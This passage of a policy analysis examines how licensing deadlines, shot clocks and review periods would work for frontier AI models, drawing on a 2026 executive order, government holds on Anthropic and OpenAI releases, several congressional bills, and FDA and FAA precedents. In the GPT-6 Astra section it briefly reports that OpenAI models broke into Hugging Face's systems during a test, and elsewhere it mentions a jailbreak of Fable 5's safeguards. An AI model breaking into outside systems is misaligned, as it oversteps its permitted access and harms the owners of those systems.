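# Decision Deadlines, Automatic Approval and Unreasonable Delay in AI Licensing

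## What a licensing deadline is and how US review of AI models is timed now

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A company needs one to sell a new medicine or run a nuclear reactor, and legislators and researchers have proposed requiring developers to get one before releasing a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the US statute that governs how federal agencies act and when courts may review them, defines a licence broadly to include a permit, a certificate, a registration or any "other form of permission".

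A licensing deadline is the rule on how long officials may take to read an application, test the product and decide, together with what happens if they take longer. Deadlines matter more for AI than for most products because the leading developers release new models every few months, so a review that would be quick for a drug could outlast a model's commercial life. But a review has little value if it ends before testers have found the danger.

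Requiring approval before release is stricter than requiring notice and a waiting period. Under a notice rule, the company tells the agency what it plans to do, waits a set number of days and then goes ahead unless the agency steps in. US merger control works roughly this way. The parties to a large merger file a notification, generally wait 30 days, and may then close the deal unless the agencies ask for more information or go to court. If the agency does nothing, a company that needs approval cannot proceed, while a company that only had to give notice can proceed once the waiting period ends. A licence that is issued automatically if the agency does not act within 60 days therefore works much like a notice rule with a 60-day wait.

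### The four parts of a deadline

Suppose a statute gives an agency 60 days to decide. An applicant learns surprisingly little from that number. To work out when an answer will come, and what to do if none does, the applicant has to know four things:

1. What starts the clock. The obvious candidate is the day the application arrives, but many agencies begin counting only after a completeness determination, which is the agency's finding that the application contains everything required.
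2. How long the clock runs. Lawyers call a fixed period, set by statute or rule, a shot clock.
3. What stops it. Stopping the clock, for example while the applicant answers a request for information, goes by the name of tolling.
4. What follows if the time runs out.

An invented case shows how much time the first and third parts can add to the second. The agency spends 25 days checking that the file is complete. The 60-day clock then starts, and partway through the agency asks for more test results, which take the applicant 30 days to produce. The agency meets its 60-day deadline, but the applicant cares about the review time, the days from submission of a model to the regulator's decision, which is 25 + 60 + 30 = 115 days.

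The fourth part largely determines whether anyone needs to take the deadline seriously. Sometimes nothing happens when an agency misses the deadline, which is then only a target. Sometimes the agency has to report its missed deadlines to Congress, which may embarrass it or affect its budget but doesn't directly help the applicant. In other cases, the applicant can ask a court for mandamus, an order that compels an official or agency to perform a legal duty, or for a similar order under the APA. Winning normally gets the applicant a decision, which may well be a refusal.

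The remaining two consequences treat the agency's silence as a decision. Under deemed denial, silence at the deadline counts as a refusal. Its usual purpose is to help the applicant, who can challenge a refusal in court but often can do little about a pending application. The judge then considers whether the applicant deserved the licence, not just whether the agency took too long, as in a delay suit. Under deemed approval, silence counts as approval. This is the only one of the five consequences that can put a product on the market without any official having decided to allow it.

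### Executive Order 14409

The United States has no licensing statute for AI models. The nearest thing to a national rule on review is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after the government grew worried that spring about AI and hacking. In April, the developer Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports that on 5 May three more companies agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examine their models before release.

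How long the government should have access to a model was contentious from the start. The lobbying firm BGR compared the signed order with an earlier draft, which Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order reduced the limit to 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the reduction a minor win for the tech industry and thought the two documents were otherwise practically the same.

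Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process, which the Director of the National Security Agency will use to determine whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". It also directs them to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can find out whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will receive it before its general release.

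The order does not provide for an application that would start the clock. Developers may give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" the model to other trusted partners. The period therefore runs back from a date the company picks, and it moves if the company changes that date. No official determines that a submission is complete, so the developer and the government could disagree in good faith about when the period began.

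The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum length for access. It sets no minimum testing period, so five days of access would satisfy the text, and it sets no deadline for reaching a conclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in the order, including a review too short to identify the risks, developers declining to take part, and criteria so narrow that they leave out important models.

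Much of the discussion of "30-day review" overlooks that the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to *trusted partners*. The order sets no time limit between that release and the public one, so a model could spend two months with a short list of approved companies without exceeding any period in the order. OpenAI found within the month that this was a real possibility.

The order has no provision for pausing the time limit. If a developer rewrites its safeguards on day 20 in response to what the testers found, it is unclear whether the count pauses, restarts or continues. The order also requires no decision by the end of the period, so nothing happens when time runs out and, strictly speaking, there is no shot clock.

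Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so an agency cannot rely on it to forbid a release on day 31. Under section 5(c), a standard provision in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer still waiting on day 45 cannot rely on the order in court.

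Section 3(c) only rules out *this section* as a source of power to license, though. Agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

### The holds of June and July 2026

Anthropic launched two models on 9 June: Mythos 5, and Fable 5, a version for general use with added safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent the weeks before the launch working with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive under export control law that barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's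 own foreign employees.

The directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It considered the evidence weak because the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* gives the administration's account, in which Amazon raised the jailbreak and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in the time it had, which Quartz (2026) put at roughly 90 minutes.

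The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could supply Mythos 5 to the entities named in an annex to the letter, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was due to be available worldwide again the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments.

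No deadline applied to this episode, and it is hard to see which one could have. A decision deadline assumes that the product stays off the market until officials decide, and this one was already in customers' hands. Licensing takes time, but a licensed developer has an approval that an agency usually has to follow a procedure to withdraw. Although Anthropic had cooperated with weeks of testing before launch, it had no such protection because the testing had not produced a decision.

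Two weeks later, on Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a short list of trusted partners. The request came out of talks with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

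The limited preview began on 26 June. Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". The procedure was informal, with OpenAI sending the government a list of customers and getting feedback on it. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that company executives could not share details of how the White House was making its choices. Meanwhile, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed there to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the outcome, citing a source who confirmed on Tuesday 7 July that OpenAI had a green light for a broad launch. The public release followed on Thursday 9 July.

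The review seems to have had some effect on the product. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with the US government (Smillie, 2026), but he did not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they made the model safer.

The government may have delayed OpenAI's launch by 13 days, but that figure is uncertain. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch on 26 June, which supports counting the whole period as delay. But Fortune (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI's human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the system before launch, so some of the wait may have been useful to the company anyway. The length of the review itself is unknown, because OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before 26 June, on a date it has not given.

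### The August framework and the models that followed

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The following Monday, a White House official announced that the agencies had finished on time and did not intend to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The threshold at which a model becomes covered is classified, and officials share it with developers only as they see fit.

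Outsiders know the framework's contents from people who attended or heard about White House briefings on the Tuesday. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop*, the framework applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, and not to open models, which anyone can download. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. The government has 30 days to review a model before release, during which the model is kept in a high-security environment with limits on employee access and a detailed log of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

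That last feature matters for timing because a deadline has to bind someone. If five offices each hold part of the review and none owns the decision, a company can't point to any one of them as late. Capacity is a related concern. CAISI, which tested GPT-5.6, has an operating budget of $15 million. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) compares this with the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates CAISI needs to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI action plan.

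Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the version they meant to release. This helps testers, because findings about an early version may not hold for the finished one. But review at this stage also delays developers the most. They can keep working on a model while an early version is tested, but a finished model sits idle during testing, so each day of review is likely to delay its release by a day.

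Even the companies in the room left with basic questions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published at the end of that week, lists how long the process would take and who would review the models among the questions still unanswered. The "30 days" apparently did not settle the first question, which fits the order's text. Companies knew how long the government might hold a model before partners received it, but not when they could expect to be finished. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

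The first big test was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and stressed that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." According to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that the government had requested no changes. Neither man said how long the review took.

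OpenAI has given a different reason for Astra's late release. It judged that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own definition. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of delay to parts of development and release while OpenAI strengthened and tested protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. The company had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. News that OpenAI was slowing Astra came on 7 August, 27 days before the release. A government review of nearly the full 30 days could have run alongside the company's own work without delaying the release further, but nobody has disclosed whether that happened.

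Google's Gemini 4 Argon is an even less clear case. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google unveiled the model on 30 September to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, and it presented the restricted release as its own precaution against misuse by hackers. The Express Tribune's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) noted that the announcement came after months of delays and gave no date for public release. There is no evidence that the government caused the delays. It is not established that the government reviewed Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5.2 at all, though Anthropic's June promise to cooperate on future models makes a review likely.

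In days, the record comes to this:

| Model | Government action | Start of restriction | End of restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Export controls, three days after launch | 12 June | 26 June for named entities; 30 June in full | 14 days; 18 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Export controls, three days after launch | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited release | 26 June | 7 July, reported green light; 9 July, public release | 11 days; 13 days |
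| GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary review before release | None known | Release began 3 September | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Voluntary early access | None known | Release to partners on 30 September | Not disclosed |

These figures show how long the restrictions lasted, not how long review took, and two episodes are a weak basis for any forecast. Both lasted less than three weeks, but they came before the framework existed, when the president's staff and a cabinet secretary were dealing personally with one company at a time. Officials may not be able to give the tenth model that kind of attention. The formal process has so far left no public record of how long things take, even though the improvised process it replaced, in June and July, left a fairly good one.

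### Is this licensing?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal think tank, argues that "voluntary" is no longer an accurate description. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the administration now sets the standards a model has to meet, has a say in who receives it early, and in practice determines when the public gets it. Companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI accepted a limited launch it plainly did not want.

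Conner objects to the government restricting AI models in secret and without a statute. Under the present arrangement, in Conner's example, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never find out. Conner does not oppose holding back dangerous models and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner asks Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Two early bills take steps toward this.

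The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, reaches the same conclusion. It describes the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Cooksey, writing for BGR when the order was new, had noted a general fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

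The White House rejects all this. When Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that each company decides for itself when to release a model and how widely. The official also called the testing and meetings voluntary and said the order bars any mandatory licensing. That last claim overstates the order, since section 3(c) only disclaims a power and does not prohibit anything done under other laws.

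Of the two companies' cases, Anthropic's supports Conner better. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that for certain recipients "a license will no longer be required", so until then one was required, and a company that ignored the requirement would have been breaking the law. The requirement came after the launch, and it applied to export rather than release, but the distinction between export and release made no practical difference to a company that could not separate foreign users from American ones.

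The government made a request of OpenAI, and no one has identified a rule that the company would have broken by launching on 26 June as planned. Conner infers that OpenAI complied because it feared Anthropic's fate, which is a reasonable inference and fits the timing. OpenAI also announced that it had received a green light from government leadership, a phrase that suggests permission. Still, a large company has plenty of reasons to oblige the White House without any threat, and Altman afterwards called the process productive and supported the testing in principle. The decisive test would be whether a developer suffered for declining the review or releasing a model over the government's objection, but none is publicly known to have done either.

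The official position that no permission is required also leaves developers with no deadline to enforce. A developer cannot demand a decision by day 30 or treat silence as approval, and it would struggle to persuade a court that an agency had unreasonably delayed an approval that the agency denies having the power to give. If Conner is right instead, the country has a licensing system with no defined start, no limit on the stage that held up GPT-5.6, no rule for stopping the clock and no consequence for running late. Altman said in July that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", but on either view OpenAI has no legal means of making the government act quickly.

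## What proposed AI laws say about review time

A statute could give developers the enforceable deadline that Executive Order 14409 does not provide. Members of Congress and outside groups have drafted many AI bills since 2024. Most of the drafts specify some period in days, but hardly any of those periods limit how long an official may take to answer a developer.

A 90-day period serves different purposes in different AI proposals, so hearing that a bill "has a 90-day review" isn't enough to tell when a model could go on sale. The draft executive order that Trump rejected in May would have limited the government's access to a model to 90 days. A 2024 Senate bill would give a regulator 90 days to finish a review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Under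 the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, a final emergency order against a model would expire after 90 days.

### Access periods, waiting periods and decision deadlines

An access period is time during which a developer must let government testers use a model. It does not by itself prevent the developer from releasing the model or require the testers to reach a conclusion.

A waiting period is a time when the developer must hold off on an action, usually releasing the model. It ends on a set date, regardless of what officials have done by then.

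A decision deadline, or shot clock, binds the agency. A separate provision determines whether the developer may proceed while waiting for the decision.

A law can provide for government access, a wait before release, or a deadline for the agency's decision without providing for the others. If 30 days of access begin on release day, they don't delay the product. A 30-day wait without access does delay it, but the government learns very little. And if the agency has 90 days to decide but the developer may release at once, the decision can come after the release. The bill with the most detailed timetable works roughly this way.

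### The 90-day review in S. 5616

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced that bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), on 19 December 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department, headed by a new Under Secretary, to review the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

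A developer would run the office's standard evaluation, then send the Under Secretary a written notice with the results. The Under Secretary "may initiate a review" and must finish it within 90 days (section 5(d)(5)). The bill doesn't require anyone to tell the developer that a review has begun.

The 90 days run from "the date of the acceptance of written notice", not from the day the notice arrives. Acceptance therefore works like a completeness determination, and the bill doesn't limit how long it can take. Once the 90 days start, nothing pauses them, even if the Under Secretary asks for more material and has to wait for the developer to produce it. An official who expects to run short of time therefore has good reason to delay accepting the notice.

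The Under Secretary then has five days to report the result. After a prohibition, the developer can ask for a second review and can ask the Secretary of Commerce to reconsider, each with a 90-day limit. The second review's 90 days start when the request arrives, so officials can't delay it by withholding acceptance. A developer that tried both in turn, filing each request the same day it received a result, could spend 90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90 = 280 days, plus however long the first acceptance took.

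The bill sets no consequence if 90 days pass without a decision, and the developer may be free to deploy without one. Section 9(a) forbids deploying a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but not one still under review. Read literally, it would let a developer that had done its evaluation submit the notice and release the model the same day. The sponsors surely didn't intend this, since they headed the provision "Pre-Deployment review".

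Regulations could close the gap, because Section 8(e) lets the Secretary set timelines for the developer's duties, including the duty to notify. A rule requiring notice 90 days before deployment would create a waiting period about as long as the review. The power to prohibit also seems to remain after a missed deadline. The Under Secretary has to notify the developer within five days of actually finishing the review, so a review that ended on day 120 could still lead to a prohibition, possibly of a model that already had customers.

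Outsiders might never learn how often that happened. The bill requires the office to report the number of reviews and their outcomes to Congress each year, but not how long the reviews took.

### Four permits at 60 days each

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published model legislation for a full licensing system, which the blogger Zvi reviewed section by section in *RTFB*. Developers of "high-concern" systems, those at or near the frontier or with a capability that could pose major security risks, would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. A randomly chosen panel of three officials would evaluate each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators.

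If a company applied for the four permits one after another and got each on the last day allowed, it would wait 240 days, not counting training time. The wait could probably be shorter, since a company might already hold its hardware permit and could perhaps apply for the weights and deployment permits together. But the deployment permit covers the final version of the model, so the company can't get it until training is over.

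Some changes would restart the review period because they would require a new permit. A developer would need a new training permit to add features it hadn't declared in its training application, and a new deployment permit to make a substantial change to the model or its user base. Zvi saw the reason for each rule but worried that companies would be applying for permits in the course of ordinary business. The burden would depend largely on whether officials approved trivial changes with little scrutiny.

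The act has a fast track, with a form of less than two pages, for uses such as fraud detection, weather forecasting and image generation. Zvi objected that eligibility should depend mostly on what a system can do rather than on its intended use.

A developer can also end up needing a permit partway through a project. Training a "medium-concern" model requires only registration and monthly tests, but if the model scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks, the developer must report it and stop training. The partly trained model would then occupy expensive hardware during the 60 days. For systems of *extremely* high concern, the new agency would have 12 months from the act's passage to define the category and 30 months to set the deployment requirements, so a model could be in the category for up to 18 months before its developer knew the requirements.

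The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet its 60-day deadline, which Zvi found too relaxed. A developer whose application goes unanswered still has no permit. Going ahead without one would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison, while training a model after a refusal would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years. The lighter penalty would apparently apply to a developer who went ahead while still waiting for a decision.

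### A ban on release without a deadline

Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would ban early release, which S. 5616 would not, but it sets no deadline for the review. Developers of advanced AI would have to participate in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Section 4(b) would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced system without meeting both duties, and the penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

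The programme must give participants a formal report on their test results, but the bill sets no deadline for the tests or the report. It does give the department 90 days to set up the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

When a developer could release its model depends on what the bill means by "participate". If handing over the requested materials is enough, the developer could release the model the same day, because the bill doesn't make release conditional on passing a test or receiving the report. If participating includes undergoing the tests, the developer has to wait for the department to finish them, however long that takes. The bill doesn't assign any official to certify that a developer has complied, so a cautious company would have to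 ask the department for written reassurance. If it received none, it could sue over unreasonable delay, but it would have no statutory deadline to cite.

S. 2938 sets no separate start date for its ban on advanced releases by developers who don't participate in the programme, yet the department has up to 90 days to create that programme. Read strictly, the bill could unintentionally halt every new advanced release for the first three months.

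### Senator Warner's access periods

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), from July, would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. This period is both the minimum time for testing and the company's minimum wait.

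The bill's 21 days are a minimum, while the executive order's voluntary 30 days are a maximum. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that the bill would not require government approval before release or compel a company to fix anything. The company could go ahead with the release on day 22 whatever the testers had found, and even if they had not started. This gives developers a predictable timetable, but officials who found a serious danger on day 20 would need some other law to stop the release.

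The 21 days are counted back from the release date, so the period can begin without an official accepting an application. But like the executive order, the bill doesn't specify whether the count restarts if the developer changes the model during that period.

Under the bill's penalty clause, a company that breaches the access rule faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model is available without "voluntary security guidance" from the NSA. The bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so the fine would keep growing until the agency issued it. The company can avoid the fine, because the Attorney General must first allow it seven calendar days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access.

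Companies would also have to register each frontier model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before release. This adds no wait if a registration counts as soon as the company files it, but if the institute has to accept it first, the bill would have the same open-ended step as S. 5616.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill with a different title, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting, and that Warner promised to keep pushing. The bill reportedly requires access 45 days before release, 24 days more than the July figure. How much the extra time would delay a developer depends on whether the government accepts an early version or insists on the final one.

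Other Senate efforts were also stuck that month. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Those bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

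### A pause with no end date, and orders that expire

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency "is up and running" and has established rules and a process for reviewing models.

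The summary gives the pause no time limit. If the agency does nothing, the pause continues, and a developer has no pending application to complain about, so only a deadline for writing the rules would help. S. 5616, another proposal, allowed 180 days to open an office and a year to issue regulations. On that schedule the pause would last about a year even if the agency met every deadline, and a new cabinet-level agency could well take longer. The sponsors would presumably accept that, since they want to stop development until someone can supervise it.

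The *FRONTIER Act* takes the opposite approach to inaction. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan. It grew out of the *Great American AI Act* discussion draft of June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. The draft therefore imposes no waiting period. It also gives large developers 30 days to publish any material change to their safety frameworks.

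The FRONTIER Act keeps the reports and audits and would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the bill's official *Section by Section* summary, a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, though the Secretary may renew it. A provisional order followed immediately by a final order would last 135 days in total.

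Under this bill, the restriction lapses if the government is too slow. Anthropic had no such protection in June, when its export restrictions lasted until the Commerce Department chose to lift them. However, the bill does not guarantee officials a chance to examine a model before its public release, so they would have to recognise an imminent catastrophe from the developer's own reports or from what happened after release. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes the bill as "still a visibility bill at heart", with strong enforcement power added.

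### Two proposals from AI companies

OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 states what happens if the evaluator runs out of time, which the congressional texts mostly do not. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block one, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" and would have little force unless the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

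This resembles deemed approval, but CAISI has no power to refuse, so there is no approval for the law to presume. It is closer to a waiting period that ends when the tests finish or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. A missed deadline would leave the public with less information about the model, but it would not allow the release of a model that CAISI could otherwise have stopped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This would restrict a company's internal use of the model. S. 5616 and S. 2938 would not cover that use, because both define deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could use an unreviewed model in its own research for a year without triggering either bill.

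Such a wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. Even if training were instant, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year and a 60-day wait about six. The wait ends automatically, so an overworked agency can't extend it. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block risky training, which together with the wait would work somewhat like merger control.

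The hard part would be defining what triggers the wait. A company could make a series of modest improvements, each producing a model not "much stronger" than the last, and never have to wait. A statute would need a measure of strength that compares each model with the last one that went through the wait. It would also need to define when the wait begins, since a developer can have a usable version of a model well before training ends.

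### Since the November elections

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, describes safety frameworks, incident reports and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", but mentions no review period. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text. If they follow the FRONTIER Act, the relevant time limit in the finished bill will be on how long an emergency stop can last.

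On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, published a proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy certain systems, and it would ban the most dangerous ones. Because developers would have to test systems before using them, the requirement would cover the internal research that concerns Amodei. Any bill now before Congress will lapse in early January 2027 if it has not passed. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and could change any of the numbers.

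The proposals differ most when officials fail to act. Suppose a developer completes its own paperwork and hands over a finished model on 1 March, and the government never replies:

| Proposal | Kind of period | What starts the count | Length | Earliest release if officials never reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Decision deadline | Acceptance of the developer's notice | 90 days | 1 March, unless regulations add a wait |
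| Center for AI Policy model act | Decision deadline, with a ban on release | Each permit application | 60 days per permit | Never |
| S. 2938 | Ban on release until the developer complies | Nothing | None | 1 March or never, depending on "participate" |
| S. 5061 (Warner, July) | Access period that is also a wait | Counts back from release | At least 21 days | 22 March |
| Warner's September bill | Access period | Counts back from release | 45 days, reportedly | 15 April, if it works like the July bill |
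| Sanders and Casar | Pause on development | Enactment | Until an agency has rules | Not until the rules exist |
| Great American AI Act draft | Duty to publish a report | Deployment | None | 1 March |
| FRONTIER Act | Limit on emergency orders | Issue of the order | 45 days, then 90, renewable | 1 March |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Wait for an evaluation | Not specified here | Until the tests end or the deadline passes | When the deadline passes |
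| Amodei's proposal | Wait before use in AI development | Undefined | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Release unaffected |

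## How statutory decision clocks start, stop and are avoided

S. 5616 would have started its 90-day clock only once an official accepted the developer's notice, and it set no penalty for missing the deadline. Both features are normal in American licensing law. The agencies that license drugs, rockets and reactors all have decision deadlines, but applicants never get a licence automatically when an agency misses one, and each agency has some control over when its clock runs. Their behaviour is the best available guide to how a similar deadline would work for AI models.

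Deadlines seem to speed agencies up modestly, according to data on federal deadlines assembled in Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in administrative law* (2008). Congress tends to set deadlines for the more important decisions, and most deadlines apply to a handful of agencies. An agency under a deadline moves staff away from work that has none. It is also more likely to take a procedural shortcut, such as issuing an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented on it.

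Statutory deadlines are common (Wu 2025), and agencies have missed more than 1,400 of them, according to Mastrodimos (2023). *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019) found that agencies regularly miss deadlines for writing regulations and sometimes never issue the regulation. Much of this evidence concerns rules rather than licences. Agencies might meet licensing deadlines more often because an applicant with money at stake can keep pressing for a decision, and drug review suggests that their record can be much better.

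### Drug review goals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drug applications under two clocks. By statute, it has 180 days after filing to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two sides agree on more time. Companies plan instead around the review goals that the FDA commits to in a letter, which it negotiates with the industry every five years. In return, drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviewers, under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992.

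For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA's current goals are to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Both periods begin after a 60-day filing period, so the goals are about 12 months from submission for standard applications and eight for priority ones.

If the FDA makes no decision by its goal date, the company gets neither an approval nor its fee back. The pressure on the agency is political and financial, because it reports its results to Congress every year and Congress has to keep renewing the fee programme. The FDA has met its 90% goals in most years, but it slipped around 2008, when Congress had just given it new drug-safety duties. That is a good record for a deadline with no legal penalty, and the fees probably explain much of it, because the companies that want quick decisions also pay for the reviewers. An AI regulator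 with the same goals but no fee income could expect to do worse.

### Launch licences

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches and re-entries, and federal law gives it 180 days after *accepting* an application to decide. If it hasn't decided by day 120, it has to tell the applicant what is delaying the decision. If it misses day 180, it has to notify two committees of Congress within 30 days, but the applicant still has no licence and can't launch.

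The FAA's own rules weaken the limit by requiring a company to consult the agency before applying, a stage that has no time limit. They also let the FAA stop the clock after accepting an application if it lacks information or if anything else prevents it from reviewing the file.

These rules make compliance with the 180-day limit hard to interpret. If a company spends a year in consultation and then 300 days in review, with the clock stopped for 130 of them, the FAA has used 170 days and is on time. Launch companies have complained to Congress about long waits before the FAA accepts their applications, but those waits don't count toward the 180 days.

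### Eighteen months for a reactor

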